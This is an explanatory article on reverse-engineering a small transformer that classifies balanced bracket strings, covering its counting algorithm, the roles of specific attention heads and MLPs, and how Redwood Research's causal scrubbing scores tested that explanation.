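# Reverse-engineering a transformer that classifies balanced bracket strings

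## What is the bracket task, and where did the exercise come from?

The balanced bracket classifier is a small neural network that takes a string of round brackets, such as `(()())`, and predicts whether every bracket has a partner. It is a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, but it is much smaller than those models and has only three layers. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, California, trained it to study how it works. They worked out by hand what algorithm it had learned, and later used it as a test case for causal scrubbing, their method for checking explanations of this kind. ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, teaches a version of the analysis as an exercise.

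The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by identifying the computation that its parts carry out. Training adjusts the numbers in a network until the outputs are right, but nobody writes down the resulting procedure, and correct answers alone do not reveal it. A language model is a hard first subject because nobody has a full specification of what it should compute, whereas the specification for brackets takes two lines. The unofficial ARENA course study guide *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, by arena-in-12-weeks, gives this as the reason for starting small. It also warns that a model can match every target and still use a different internal method from the expected one. Redwood also wanted a task that a simple algorithm solves, so that researchers could concentrate on finding a clear explanation and then validating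 it carefully.

### Counting from either end

A string of `(` and `)` is balanced if every bracket can be paired so that each `(` comes before its `)`. The usual check reads the string from left to right with a counter that starts at zero, adding one for each `(` and subtracting one for each `)`. The string is balanced if the counter never drops below zero and finishes at zero. For `(()())`, the counter runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, so the string is balanced. For `)(()()`, it drops to −1 immediately because the first `)` has no `(` before it. For `(()(()`, it never goes negative but finishes at 2 because two brackets are still open.

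Reading from the right works equally well if you add one for each `)` and subtract one for each `(`. In a string with as many `(` as `)`, the surplus of `(` to the left of any point equals the surplus of `)` to its right, so the two counters match there. In a string with unequal counts the counters can disagree, but such a string is unbalanced anyway. The direction can change which tests an unbalanced string fails. For example, the counter for `(()(()` never drops below zero from the left, but from the right it reads 1, 0, −1 over the first three brackets. This matters because the analysis of the network sorts failures by the right-to-left reading.

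The trained network appears to work from the right, and with proportions in place of a counter. Write $p_i$, the open-proportion, for the share of brackets that are `(` in the part of the string from position $i$ to the right-hand end. If that part contains $m$ brackets, the right-to-left counter stands at $m(1 - 2p_i)$. The counter is therefore zero exactly when $p_i = 0.5$, and negative exactly when $p_i > 0.5$. Three tests follow:

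- The count test passes if $p_1 = 0.5$, that is, if the whole string has as many `(` as `)`. ARENA calls a failure here a total elevation failure.
- The start-open count test passes if the string passes the count test and also begins with `(`. Redwood writes this one as count(.
- The horizon test passes if $p_i \le 0.5$ at every position. ARENA calls a failure a negative failure.

A string is balanced if and only if it passes the count test and the horizon test. (Redwood's published account says at one point that the horizon test fails when the proportion is less than 0.5. That is a slip; it fails when the proportion is greater.)

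Four short strings show how the tests come apart.

| String | $p_4$ | $p_3$ | $p_2$ | $p_1$ | Count | Start-open count | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | pass | pass | pass |
| `()))` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | fail | fail | pass |
| `())(` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | pass | pass | fail |
| `)()(` | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | pass | fail | fail |

The last two brackets of `(())` are both `)`, so counting from the right gives $p_4 = p_3 = 0$. Position 2 adds a `(`, so $p_2 = 1/3$, and position 1 adds another, so $p_1 = 2/4 = 0.5$. The proportion never exceeds 0.5.

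The string `()))` passes the horizon test but fails the count test, and therefore the start-open count test too. Reading from the right, the first three brackets are all closing ones, and the `(` at position 1 raises the proportion of opening brackets only to 1/4. (Read from the left, the string would fail both the horizon test and the count test.) The string `())(` has matching totals and starts with `(`, but its last bracket is a `(` with nothing after it to close it. So $p_4 = 1$, and the string fails the horizon test because one position over the limit is enough, even though the proportion falls back to 1/2 at position 3.

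The string `)()(` has equal counts but begins with `)`. It goes over the limit at positions 4 and 2. Any string of $n$ brackets with equal counts that starts with `)` fails the horizon test at position 2, because removing the first bracket leaves $n/2$ opening brackets among $n - 1$, which is more than half. Checking the first bracket separately is therefore logically redundant, but the trained network does it anyway, so the start-open count test needs its own name.

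### The parts of a transformer

A transformer processes its input as tokens, the units in its vocabulary. Here each bracket is one token. The other three tokens are a start token at position 0, an end token after the last bracket, and a padding token that fills out shorter strings. The network converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

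From then on, each position carries one vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The final vector at each position is therefore the sum of the starting vector and every component's contribution. Much of the later analysis splits that sum back into its terms.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns a weight to every position it can draw on, and the weights add up to one. The full grid of weights is the head's attention pattern, and it records where the head takes information from. What the head then writes is a separate matter. Its OV map, the product of two learned matrices called the value and output matrices, converts the vector at a source position into the vector that the head will add at the destination. With $A_{ij}$ for the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $x_j$ for the vector the head reads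 at $j$, the head adds

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

to the residual stream at position $i$. This is a weighted average, and averages are a clue to why the network would track proportions. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the rest of the string gets something like $p_i$ almost for free, whereas a running counter would need a sum whose size grows with the length of the string.

After the attention heads, each layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. This cutoff at zero allows a set of neurons to turn a smoothly varying quantity into something close to a yes or no, such as whether a proportion exceeds 0.5.

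Before each of these blocks, and once more at the end, a step called LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size. This step is easy to overlook, but it complicates analysis because the rescaling depends on the whole vector, so each component's effect depends slightly on all the others. Tracing a path through the network as a chain of matrix multiplications is therefore an approximation, and arena-in-12-weeks cautions that an analyst may miss a path the network does use or overrate one that matters little.

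A final matrix converts the vector into two logits, or raw scores, one for "balanced" and one for "unbalanced". Only the difference between them affects the classification. The more one logit exceeds the other, the closer the network's probability for that class is to 1.

### The network and its training strings

Redwood's network has three layers, each with two attention heads and one MLP. Layers and heads are numbered from 0, so head 2.1 is the second head in the last layer. According to arena-in-12-weeks, the checkpoint (a saved copy of the network's weights) that ARENA supplies has a 56-dimensional residual stream and 56 neurons in each MLP. The whole network therefore has 168 neurons, few enough to plot one by one.

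Strings can be up to 40 brackets long. The start and end tokens bring the input to 42 positions, and padding fills any positions a shorter string leaves empty. A mask stops the attention heads from giving any weight to the padding.

Two design choices shape what the network can learn. First, its attention heads can take information from either side of a position, whereas most language models let a position draw only on earlier ones. Second, the classifier reads its answer from position 0, which holds the start token. All the brackets lie to the right of that position, and only attention moves information between positions, so whatever the network computes about the string has to reach position 0 through a head. Redwood's researchers suspect that this is also why the network scans from right to left, because the tally is then complete at the left end of the string, next to position 0.

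The training set contained 100,000 labelled strings. About 92% were random strings of even length. The rest were the empty string, strings of odd length, and adversarial strings that had fooled other models.

Random strings alone would have made poor training data. Only about 0.6% of all possible 40-bracket strings are balanced, so a network that always answered "unbalanced" would score above 99%. Redwood added balanced strings until they made up about 26% of the set. (The same description calls the set class-balanced, which normally means half and half, but the share would stay under a third even if all the special and adversarial strings were balanced.) Only about one random 40-bracket string in eight has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the count test rejects the other seven and the horizon test decides only the remaining one. Several features of a string can predict the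 label nearly as well as the true rule, which later made it harder to tell a correct explanation from a nearly correct one.

The trained network classifies 99.99% of the random strings correctly but struggles with the adversarial ones. Redwood used only the random set in its published experiments, partly for convenience and partly because it is easier to explain something a network really does. The researchers later wrote that if they redid the project, they would train only on random strings.

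### From Redwood to ARENA

Redwood Research did not publish its first analysis of the network. The public account dates from late 2022, when Redwood introduced causal scrubbing, a method that tests an explanation by swapping in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should not matter. The bracket network was one of the method's first subjects. That winter Redwood also recruited a larger group for a programme called REMIX, which was to produce many more explanations of this kind, and cited the work on "models trained on algorithmic tasks" as an example to follow.

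During the same period, Redwood Research ran its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) twice, in January and August 2022. The first run had 28 participants, who spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs and built well-known networks from scratch. When it advertised the second run, Redwood expected to include more systematic material on transformer interpretability, because its staff had spent much of the time since January on their own research in the area. The bracket network would have fitted well there, but the announcement does not mention it. Other organisers advertised a shortened rerun in *Apply to a small iteration of MLAB in Oxford*. It gave a full day to "transformer interpretability on algorithmic tasks", again without specifying the tasks. It is reasonable to guess that brackets were among them, but this is only a guess.

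MLAB's influence on ARENA is better documented. ARENA stands for Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, and its second run took place from 22 May to 30 June 2023. In *ARENA 2.0*, McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) name MLAB as one source of the curriculum, alongside a deep learning course by the researcher Jacob Hilton and feedback from ARENA's first run. *How ARENA course material gets made*, by the writer of much of that material, says that most of the first chapter is based on MLAB's exercises. But that chapter covers the basics of machine learning, and the bracket exercise is in the next one, on transformers, where several sections grew out of tutorials by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. MLAB's influence on the course therefore doesn't establish how this exercise came to be included.

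It is also not certain that ARENA distributes Redwood's own weights. A footnote in *How ARENA course material gets made* refers to "the bracket classifier model" as one that Redwood had already worked on. The two networks have the same number of layers and heads, and the answer is read from the same place in both. They may well be the same network, but until someone compares the weights, we can't assume that a measurement on one holds exactly for the other.

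For its second run, ARENA listed classifying bracket strings as a highlight of the transformer chapter, along with a network trained on modular arithmetic. The exercise has stayed in the course through several revisions. In August 2026 it was still in the same chapter, as set 1.5.1, "Balanced Bracket Classifier", according to *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026).

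## How does the transformer decide whether a string is balanced?

Redwood's researchers concluded that the network runs two tests side by side and combines the results at the start token. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, describe the computation roughly as follows:

1. At each bracket, head 0.0 writes the open-proportion $p_i$ into the residual stream.
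2. The MLPs in layers 0 and 1 turn $p_i$ into yes-or-no features. At position 1 they compute the start-open count test, and at every position they compute whether the horizon test passes there.
3. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result of the start-open count test from position 1 to position 0, where the classifier reads its answer.
4. Head 2.1 checks whether the horizon test passed at every position and writes the outcome to position 0.

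Heads 0.1 and 1.1 and the last MLP have no role in this account. The evidence for the four steps is uneven, and it is strongest for head 0.0, where Redwood could work out most of the mechanism from the weights.

### Head 0.0 writes the proportion

An attention head computes a score $s_{ij}$ for each pair of positions, then converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

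In layer 0, no information has moved between positions yet, so each attention score depends only on the tokens and positions of the destination and source. Redwood found that when the destination holds a `(`, the score hardly changes with the kind of bracket at the source. The weights there depend only on the destination's position and the string's length. To a first approximation, head 0.0 gives equal weight to the destination and everything to its right, and none to anything on its left. If that stretch contains $m$ brackets, each gets a weight of $1/m$.

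The other half of the mechanism is the vector that the head contributes for each source bracket, before weighting. This vector, $W_{OV}x_j$, depends only on the bracket and its position, so there are 80 cases (two kinds of bracket at 40 positions). Redwood averaged the `(` vectors over all positions to get $h_{\text{open}}$, and the `)` vectors to get $h_{\text{close}}$. It then compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite vectors. Every `(` vector has a similarity of at least 0.994 with $h_{\text{open}}$, and every `)` vector has a similarity of at least 0.995 with $h_{\text{close}}$. The two averages have a similarity of −0.995, so they point about 174 degrees apart.

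So the head writes nearly the same thing for a `(` wherever it stands, and nearly the reverse for a `)`. A share $p_i$ of the weight falls on opening brackets and the remaining $1 - p_i$ on closing ones, so the output at position $i$ is approximately

$$p_i\,h_{\text{open}} + (1-p_i)\,h_{\text{close}}.$$

Now let $d = (h_{\text{open}} - h_{\text{close}})/2$. The same expression becomes

$$\frac{h_{\text{open}} + h_{\text{close}}}{2} + (2p_i - 1)\,d.$$

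The first term is constant. The string affects only the second term, where $p_i$ sets how far the output lies along the fixed vector $d$. In this sense, the network stores the open-proportion along a single direction.

That much would hold even if $h_{\text{open}}$ and $h_{\text{close}}$ were not opposites, as long as each stayed the same across positions. Their opposition adds something useful. If the two vectors also have similar lengths, the constant term nearly cancels and the output is close to $(2p_i - 1)d$, which is the formula Redwood uses. It points one way when opening brackets are in the majority, the other way when closing brackets are, and vanishes at $p_i = 0.5$, the boundary that both tests need. (The head also gives some weight to the start and end tokens, but Redwood found that this makes no noticeable difference.)

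The head produces a proportion because its attention weights must add up to one. A right-to-left counter would stand at 1 after reading a final `)` and at 5 after reading a final `)))))`. Head 0.0 writes about $-d$ in both cases, because the average of five identical vectors is the same as one of them. In general, if the counter stands at $c_i$ after $m$ brackets, the head writes about $-(c_i/m)\,d$.

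Dividing by $m$ loses the size of the count, which neither test needs, but preserves its sign and keeps a count of zero at zero. In a long string, though, the result can be close to zero even when the brackets don't balance. A 40-bracket string with 19 opening and 21 closing brackets has $2p_1 - 1 = -0.05$, which the network has to distinguish from zero. At the last bracket of any string, the same quantity is either −1 or 1.

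Redwood's finding about the scores covers destinations that hold a `(`, so the formula for $p_i$ applies there but may not apply at a `)`. The two tests need the formula only at a `(`. When the string is read from the right, the counter goes down only at a `(`, so any string that fails the horizon test first fails it at a `(`. In the count test, $p_1$ matters only if the string begins with `(`, since a string that begins with `)` is unbalanced whatever its totals. This may be why the network checks the first bracket separately even though the check is logically redundant, but that is a guess from the arithmetic that Redwood did not test.

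### From a proportion to a yes or no

The tests need thresholds, which a quantity that varies smoothly along $d$ doesn't provide. A string with $p_1 = 0.475$ should get the same result as one with $p_1 = 0$, and a different result from one with $p_1 = 0.5$. According to Redwood's account, the MLPs in layers 0 and 1 convert the smooth quantity into a thresholded one.

It is not a hard job for neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. Write $s = 2p_i - 1$ and $r(x) = \max(0, x)$, and consider

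$$g(s) = r(40s) - r(40s - 1).$$

Computing this function requires two neurons. It is 0 whenever $s$ is zero or negative, and 1 whenever $s$ is at least 1/40. In a string of up to 40 brackets, the smallest positive value of $s$ is 1/39 (20 opening brackets among 39), so $s$ never falls between 0 and 1/40. At any position, $g(s)$ is therefore 1 if the horizon test fails there and 0 if it passes. The count test has to detect a surplus of either kind of bracket, and $g(s) + g(-s)$ at position 1 does that with four neurons, while each MLP in the ARENA checkpoint has 56.

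This construction shows only that the conversion takes little computation. The trained neurons may not work this way, and LayerNorm rescales the vector before each MLP, so a real neuron receives $s$ multiplied by a factor that depends on the rest of the vector.

Checking that the string starts with an open bracket requires no extra components. The residual stream at position 1 still contains the first bracket's vector alongside the output of head 0.0, so an MLP at that position has access to both.

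Head 1.0 runs before the layer 1 MLP, so it can copy only what the layer 0 MLP has produced. Ignoring LayerNorm, a head's output for fixed attention weights is a linear function of the vectors it reads, so copying alone could not turn a surplus of `(` and a surplus of `)` into the same "unbalanced" signal. If head 1.0 carries the result of the count test, some version of that result must exist by the end of layer 0.

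There is less direct evidence about the neurons. arena-in-12-weeks describes plots in which MLP activity separates strings with equal counts from those with unequal counts in a threshold-like way. As the guide points out, such plots show an association and do not establish that the network needs those neurons. A neuron's activity could track the count closely even if later layers did not use its output.

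### Getting the results to the start token

The simplest step in the circuit is moving the result of the start-open count test to position 0. Heads 1.0 and 2.0, one layer apart, both write it there in a direction that the final matrix turns into evidence for one class or the other. Redwood reports this duplication but gives no reason for it.

Head 2.1 has a harder task because a horizon failure can occur anywhere. If the head averaged evenly over a 40-bracket string with one failed position, that position would supply only 1/40 of what the head writes. Redwood's researchers observed that head 2.1 instead concentrates its attention on failed positions. Information about failure at a position then both raises that position's attention score and makes the vector the head copies from there point towards "unbalanced".

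Softmax makes the first effect strong. Suppose a failed position scores $\Delta$ higher than the 39 others, which all score the same. Its weight is

$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + 39},$$

which reaches one half when $\Delta$ is about 3.7. A moderate gap in the scores is enough for a single failure to dominate the output. If no position has failed, the head has only passing positions to draw on and pushes towards "balanced".

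The strings `()))` and `())(` show the two branches working separately. Each entry below is $2p_i - 1$, the multiple of $d$ that an idealised head 0.0 would write at that position.

| String | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` | −1/2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| `())(` | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | 1 |

In `()))`, position 1 holds an opening bracket but its entry is −1/2, so the MLPs register unequal counts there. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy this failure to position 0 and push towards "unbalanced". No entry is positive, so the horizon test passes everywhere and head 2.1 pushes towards "balanced". The correct answer is "unbalanced", so the push from the failed test has to outweigh the push from the passed one. The circuit therefore works as an AND only if the contributions have the right sizes as well as the right directions.

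In `())(`, position 1 again holds an opening bracket, but this time its entry is 0, so the start-open count test passes and heads 1.0 and 2.0 push towards "balanced". The entry at position 3 is also 0, which counts as a pass. But the entry at position 4 is 1, so the MLPs mark a horizon failure there. Head 2.1 puts most of its weight on that position, and its output pushes towards "unbalanced".

### What heads 2.0 and 2.1 contribute

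Head 2.1 attends to failed positions, but this does not prove that the network relies on it to detect them. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution. Li and colleagues trained 270 bracket classifiers with one to three layers. Each position could draw only on itself and earlier positions, and the classifier read its answer at the end of the string. Some networks developed left-to-right counterparts of head 2.1, which give extra weight to positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far. Heads that track nesting depth, including these, never appeared in the first layer of any network, which fits the idea that a network has to compute a tally before it can search for a violation. Networks with depth-tracking heads also tended to follow the full nesting rule on new strings rather than just compare totals.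 But when Li and colleagues disabled depth-tracking heads, they found that some types had been making networks less likely to follow the nesting rule.

For the Redwood network there is a more direct measurement, of how far each head's output pushes the answer. Let $x$ be the output of head 2.0 at position 0, $y$ the sum of everything else in the residual stream there, and $f$ the final LayerNorm and linear layer, so that the network's answer is $f(x + y)$. Chan and colleagues kept $x$ from the string in question, replaced $y$ with the corresponding sum $y'$ from randomly chosen strings, and averaged the result:

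$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[f(x + y')\big].$$

Averaging over many values of $y'$ is one way to handle LayerNorm. Approximating LayerNorm as linear gave similar results. The researchers repeated the measurement for head 2.1 and plotted each string as a point, with head 2.0's influence on the horizontal axis and head 2.1's on the vertical.

If each head performed its own test perfectly, the points would form four clusters, one in each quarter of the plot. Only two of the four groups of strings matched this prediction.

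| Strings | Predicted push, head 2.0 | Predicted push, head 2.1 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass both tests | balanced | balanced | as predicted |
| Fail only the start-open count test | unbalanced | balanced | as predicted |
| Fail only the horizon test | balanced | unbalanced | head 2.0 pushes about half towards "unbalanced" |
| Fail both tests | unbalanced | unbalanced | head 2.1 pushes some towards "balanced" |

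The plot also supports the start-open part of the count test. Strings such as `)()(` have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a head that checked only the totals would treat them as balanced. Head 2.0 pushes them towards "unbalanced", and Redwood reports similar results for head 1.0.

These two mismatches may not reduce the network's accuracy much. When head 2.0 pushes a string that fails only the horizon test towards "unbalanced", it adds correct evidence to head 2.1's. When head 2.1 misses a string that fails both tests, head 2.0 can still push it towards "unbalanced". The mismatches count against the explanation because they show that the heads respond to something other than the tests the explanation assigns to them.

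The mismatch for head 2.0 affects half of the horizon-only failures, which is too many to dismiss, even though these failures make up a little under 6% of random 40-bracket strings. Redwood had some initial evidence of a route that would explain it. Head 1.1, which plays no part in the main explanation, seems to recognise some horizon failures and write that information at position 1. Head 2.0 reads from position 1 and would carry the information to the start token along with the count result. Head 1.0 is in the same layer as head 1.1, so it could not read this information. If this route fully explains the mismatch, head 1.0 should not show it.

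The strings that head 2.1 misses often end in `(` but have far more closing brackets than opening ones. The last bracket gives $p_n = 1$, the clearest possible horizon failure. But head 0.0 also gives some weight to brackets on the left, and nearly all of those are `)` in these strings, so the tally it writes at the last position can look like a pass.

arena-in-12-weeks made a similar plot for the checkpoint that ARENA supplies, using 3,604 strings. Count failures move the points mainly along head 2.0's axis, horizon failures mainly along head 2.1's, and strings that fail both tests get a push from both heads. The guide describes this as a division of labour with some overlap, which seems the right reading of Redwood's plot too. Its plot leaves out strings that begin with `)`, so it offers no second look at the start-open check.

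### The horizon features

The explanation of the count branch starts with one vector, head 0.0's output at position 1, and gives a formula that predicts it from $p_1$. The explanation of the horizon branch is less specific. Redwood's researchers say that head 0.0 and the first two MLPs together supply a yes or no at every position, but they do not say which neurons set the threshold or what each MLP contributes. They called their explanation of head 2.1's input "especially vague", and arena-in-12-weeks also rates the evidence for this branch as weaker.

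The horizon branch is harder to explain because its result has to be right at up to 40 positions, each with a different number of brackets to its right, while the count result has to be right at only one. A surplus of one opening bracket gives $2p_i - 1 = 1$ at the end of the string but only 1/39 when the stretch contains 39 brackets. A full explanation would have to show how the same MLP weights, applied at every position, handle both values.

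Evidence also suggests that the features are not quite the horizon test. Head 2.1 can get an "unbalanced" signal from a position where the test passes. It also gets some information about the last bracket in the string from the position of the end token, which holds no bracket. Redwood's researchers first suspected this when they swapped the head's input at one position at a time and looked for patterns in the strings on which the altered network did badly.

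## How well does that explanation survive testing?

The plot of heads 2.0 and 2.1 showed that the explanation is incomplete. Causal scrubbing measures how much of the network's performance the explanation accounts for. An explanation that covers only what three heads write at position 0 recovers 93% of the loss. One that also covers how those heads get their information recovers 72%. Both figures are less impressive than they seem, because a constant guess would score about 87% on the same scale.

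### One test, step by step

To use causal scrubbing, a researcher writes the explanation as a small diagram that shows which parts of the network matter and which feature of the string each part computes. The diagram implies that some outputs can be swapped without hurting the network's performance. If a head computes only whether a string passes the count test, its output can be replaced with its output on any other string with the same result, while a component that doesn't matter can take its output from any string. Causal scrubbing makes all these swaps at once, choosing the replacement strings at random, and measures how much worse the network performs.

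Redwood's first hypothesis was that heads 1.0 and 2.0 compute the plain count test, that head 2.1 computes the horizon test, and that the network answers "balanced" only if both pass. The hypothesis concerned only what each head adds directly to the residual stream at position 0, and not its effects through later components. One round of the test goes like this:

1. Pick a random reference string, say `(())`, and note its label, "balanced".
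2. For head 1.0, pick a random string that agrees with the reference on the count test, such as `()()`, and keep the head's output on that string. Do the same for head 2.0 with a separate string. Here `)()(` qualifies, because its counts are equal.
3. For head 2.1, pick a string that agrees with the reference on the horizon test. The string `()))` qualifies even though it fails the count test.
4. Take everything else in the final residual stream from one more random string, with no conditions on it.
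5. Add the pieces together, apply the final LayerNorm and linear layer, and compute the loss against the label of the reference string.

The network never runs on `(())` itself. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should still be "balanced", because every swapped-in output reflects the same test result that `(())` would give. Chan and colleagues ran each experiment on 2,000 such combinations.

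The test swaps in real activations rather than zeros or averages because calling a component unimportant means that its output carries no useful information about this particular string. The network may still need that output to have its usual size and spread, which a zero would also disturb.

The loss for one string is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. It is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. The untouched network has an average loss of 0.0003. Shuffling its outputs across strings raises the average to 4.30. Redwood's score places each scrubbed network between these two:

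$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}}$$

The first hypothesis gave a loss of 0.52, so it recovered $1 - (0.52 - 0.0003)/4.30$, or about 88%, of the loss. (For the scale to reach exactly 0%, the denominator should be $L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}$, but the difference is negligible here.)

### More detail, lower scores

In that first test, the average loss was 1.31 on balanced strings but only 0.25 on unbalanced ones. The swap of `)()(` in step 2 explains the gap, because head 2.0 pushes that string towards "unbalanced", which is wrong when the reference string is balanced.

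The start-open count test rules out that swap. When Redwood's researchers replaced the plain count test with it, the loss on balanced strings fell to 0.65 and the score rose to 93%. The change also meant that unbalanced reference strings could receive head outputs from strings like `)()(`. If those outputs had looked balanced, the loss on unbalanced strings would have risen. It fell slightly, to 0.18, which is decent evidence that the two heads do respond to the first bracket.

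The researchers then traced the count branch back to its source. In this version, heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend only on the first bracket's own vector and head 0.0's output at position 1. The researchers took these from two different strings. The string supplying the bracket's vector had to agree on whether it began with `(`, and the one supplying head 0.0's output had to agree on the start-open count test. The score dropped to 88%. When they instead took head 0.0's output from a random string as a control, the score was 84%.

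The gap between 88% and 84% is evidence that head 0.0 matters, but it is small. A score of 84% corresponds to a loss of about 0.69, compared with 0.55 when head 0.0's output agrees on the test and 0.30 before the tracing began. Specifying head 0.0's output therefore recovers only a little over a third of the difference between 0.69 and 0.30. The rest must depend on routes or details that the explanation leaves out. One candidate is the suspected route from head 1.1 through head 2.0, which this test fills with random activations.

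A more precise version of the test split head 0.0's output into the part that the open-proportion formula predicts and a remainder, then replaced the remainder with one from any string. The score stayed at 88%, so the network seems to use the part that the formula predicts. Chan and colleagues point out that this result adds no evidence that the head computes the right proportion for each string, because errors in the proportion would already have lowered the previous score.

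The horizon branch did worse, scoring 77%. In this test, the researchers took head 2.1's input at each position from a different string. That string had to match the one chosen for head 2.1 only on whether the horizon test passes at that position. Performance suffered almost entirely on balanced strings, whose average loss was 3.61.

One bad position is enough to cause this, because head 2.1 concentrates its attention on anything that resembles a horizon failure. A 40-bracket string now needs inputs from 40 separate strings. Suppose 5% of the positions that pass the test still carry some failure signal. The chance that all 40 are free of that signal is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%. The model would then classify most long balanced strings as unbalanced, even though the explanation is right at 95% of positions.

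Many of these stray signals come from the attention that head 0.0 leaks to the left. Redwood's researchers modelled the leak with an adjusted open-proportion:

$$\tilde p_i = (1 - b_i)\,p_i + b_i\,u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the share of `(` among the brackets to the left of position $i$, and $b_i$ is the total weight the head gives to all of those brackets. The researchers estimated $b_i$ from the head's attention pattern. This weight depends on the position and the string's length, but not on which brackets the string contains.

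In the string `((((()`, $p_5 = 1/2$, so position 5 passes the horizon test. But every bracket to its left is a `(`, so $u_5 = 1$, and any leak lifts the adjusted value above 1/2. If $b_5$ were 0.1, the adjusted value would be 0.55. Head 2.1 can then get a failure signal from a position that passes the plain test. This matters only when causal scrubbing splices that position into a balanced string, because the original string is unbalanced anyway.

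The adjusted test still gives the right final answer. For a string of $n$ brackets, subtracting $p_1$ from the adjusted value gives

$$\tilde p_i - p_1 = \left(\frac{i-1}{n} - b_i\right)(p_i - u_i).$$

After position 1, the measured $b_i$ is always smaller than $(i-1)/n$, so the first factor is positive. If the string passes the count test, then $p_1 = 1/2$, and $p_i$ is above $u_i$ exactly when it is above 1/2. The adjusted and plain horizon tests therefore agree at every position. If the string fails the count test, it is unbalanced regardless of the horizon test's result.

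The adjusted test raised the score for the horizon branch from 77% to 84%, and the gain came from balanced strings. Combining the detailed versions of both branches lowered the score to 72%. The combined loss of 1.22 is close to the sum of the two separate losses, 0.53 and 0.68, so the errors in the two branches seem to be mostly additive.

### What the scores mean

The last row of this table is simple arithmetic from the share of balanced strings. The other rows are Redwood's results.

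| Version tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Three heads, plain count test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Three heads, start-open count test | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Count branch traced to head 0.0 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Count branch with the formula for head 0.0 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Horizon branch split by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
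| Horizon branch with the adjusted proportion | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both branches in detail | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Outputs shuffled across strings | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| Constant guess | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |

About 26% of the strings are balanced, so always answering "unbalanced" is right 74% of the time. A guesser who gives every string a 26% chance of being balanced has an average loss of

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) \approx 0.57.$$

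The constant guess ignores the string, yet recovers 87% of the loss. The combined explanation, at 1.22, does much worse. Only the version with the start-open count test beats the constant guess by a clear margin. Three others score between 0.52 and 0.55, with standard errors of about 0.04, which is too close to the constant guess to tell whether they beat it.

The scale is this generous because the shuffled baseline is very easy to beat. The network's outputs are nearly always highly confident, so shuffling them produces confident wrong answers on about 38% of strings, with an average loss of about 11 each. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is worse than a calibrated guess, and they call the percentage "not very meaningful as a fraction". They consider the scores useful for comparing explanations, but not for judging whether any of those explanations is good.

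The loss of 1.22 is also less damning than it looks, because it partly reflects the network's confidence. The scrubbed network still classifies 82% of strings correctly. If you kept its answers but attached a confidence of 82% to each one, the loss would be about 0.47, which is lower than that of a constant guess. Redwood's researchers similarly expect that rescaling the scrubbed network's outputs would bring its loss well below the constant guess's. In defense of the result, they also point out that the high-level claims about the three heads held up best, and that refinements such as the adjusted proportion raised the score. These points seem fair, but going from 74% to 82% is a modest gain for an explanation of a network that is right 99.99% of the time.

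High scores can mislead too. If the researchers had run only the first test, they could not have told from the 88% score that the plain count test was the wrong feature, because it is closely correlated with the right one. Chan and colleagues expect all their claims to miss some nuance of this kind.

In one case, a more specific hypothesis scored higher because the test diluted the stray failure signals. The researchers split head 2.1's input at each position into several terms and took each term from a separate string. Mixing the terms this way raised the score from 77% to 84% without the adjusted proportion. But a hypothesis that permits terms from separate strings also permits taking them all from the same string, which brings the score back to 77%. The researchers rejected the improvement and suggested letting an adversary choose among the permitted swaps.

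A few months after publication, one of the method's designers admitted being confused about what the numbers meant. The researcher proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

### Do other networks solve brackets the same way?

Redwood's scores describe one network on one set of strings. The 270 classifiers that Li and colleagues trained show how much the result can vary. The researchers deliberately chose training data that fit more than one rule. Half the strings were balanced, and the other half failed both the count test and the left-to-right version of the horizon test, so a network could classify every training string correctly by comparing totals alone. They then tested each network on 1,000 strings with equal counts in the wrong order, such as `)()(`. Comparing totals would not have been enough for Redwood's network,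 because its training set included strings that fail only the horizon test.

All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but they classified the new strings differently from one another. Some followed the counting rule and some the full nesting rule. A small group accepted any string that began with `(`. They can't have relied on this shortcut in training, because it would have misclassified half the unbalanced strings. These networks all had one layer and were trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the network suppresses it only on familiar kinds of string. The redundant first-bracket check in Redwood's network could have a similar origin, but that is speculation.

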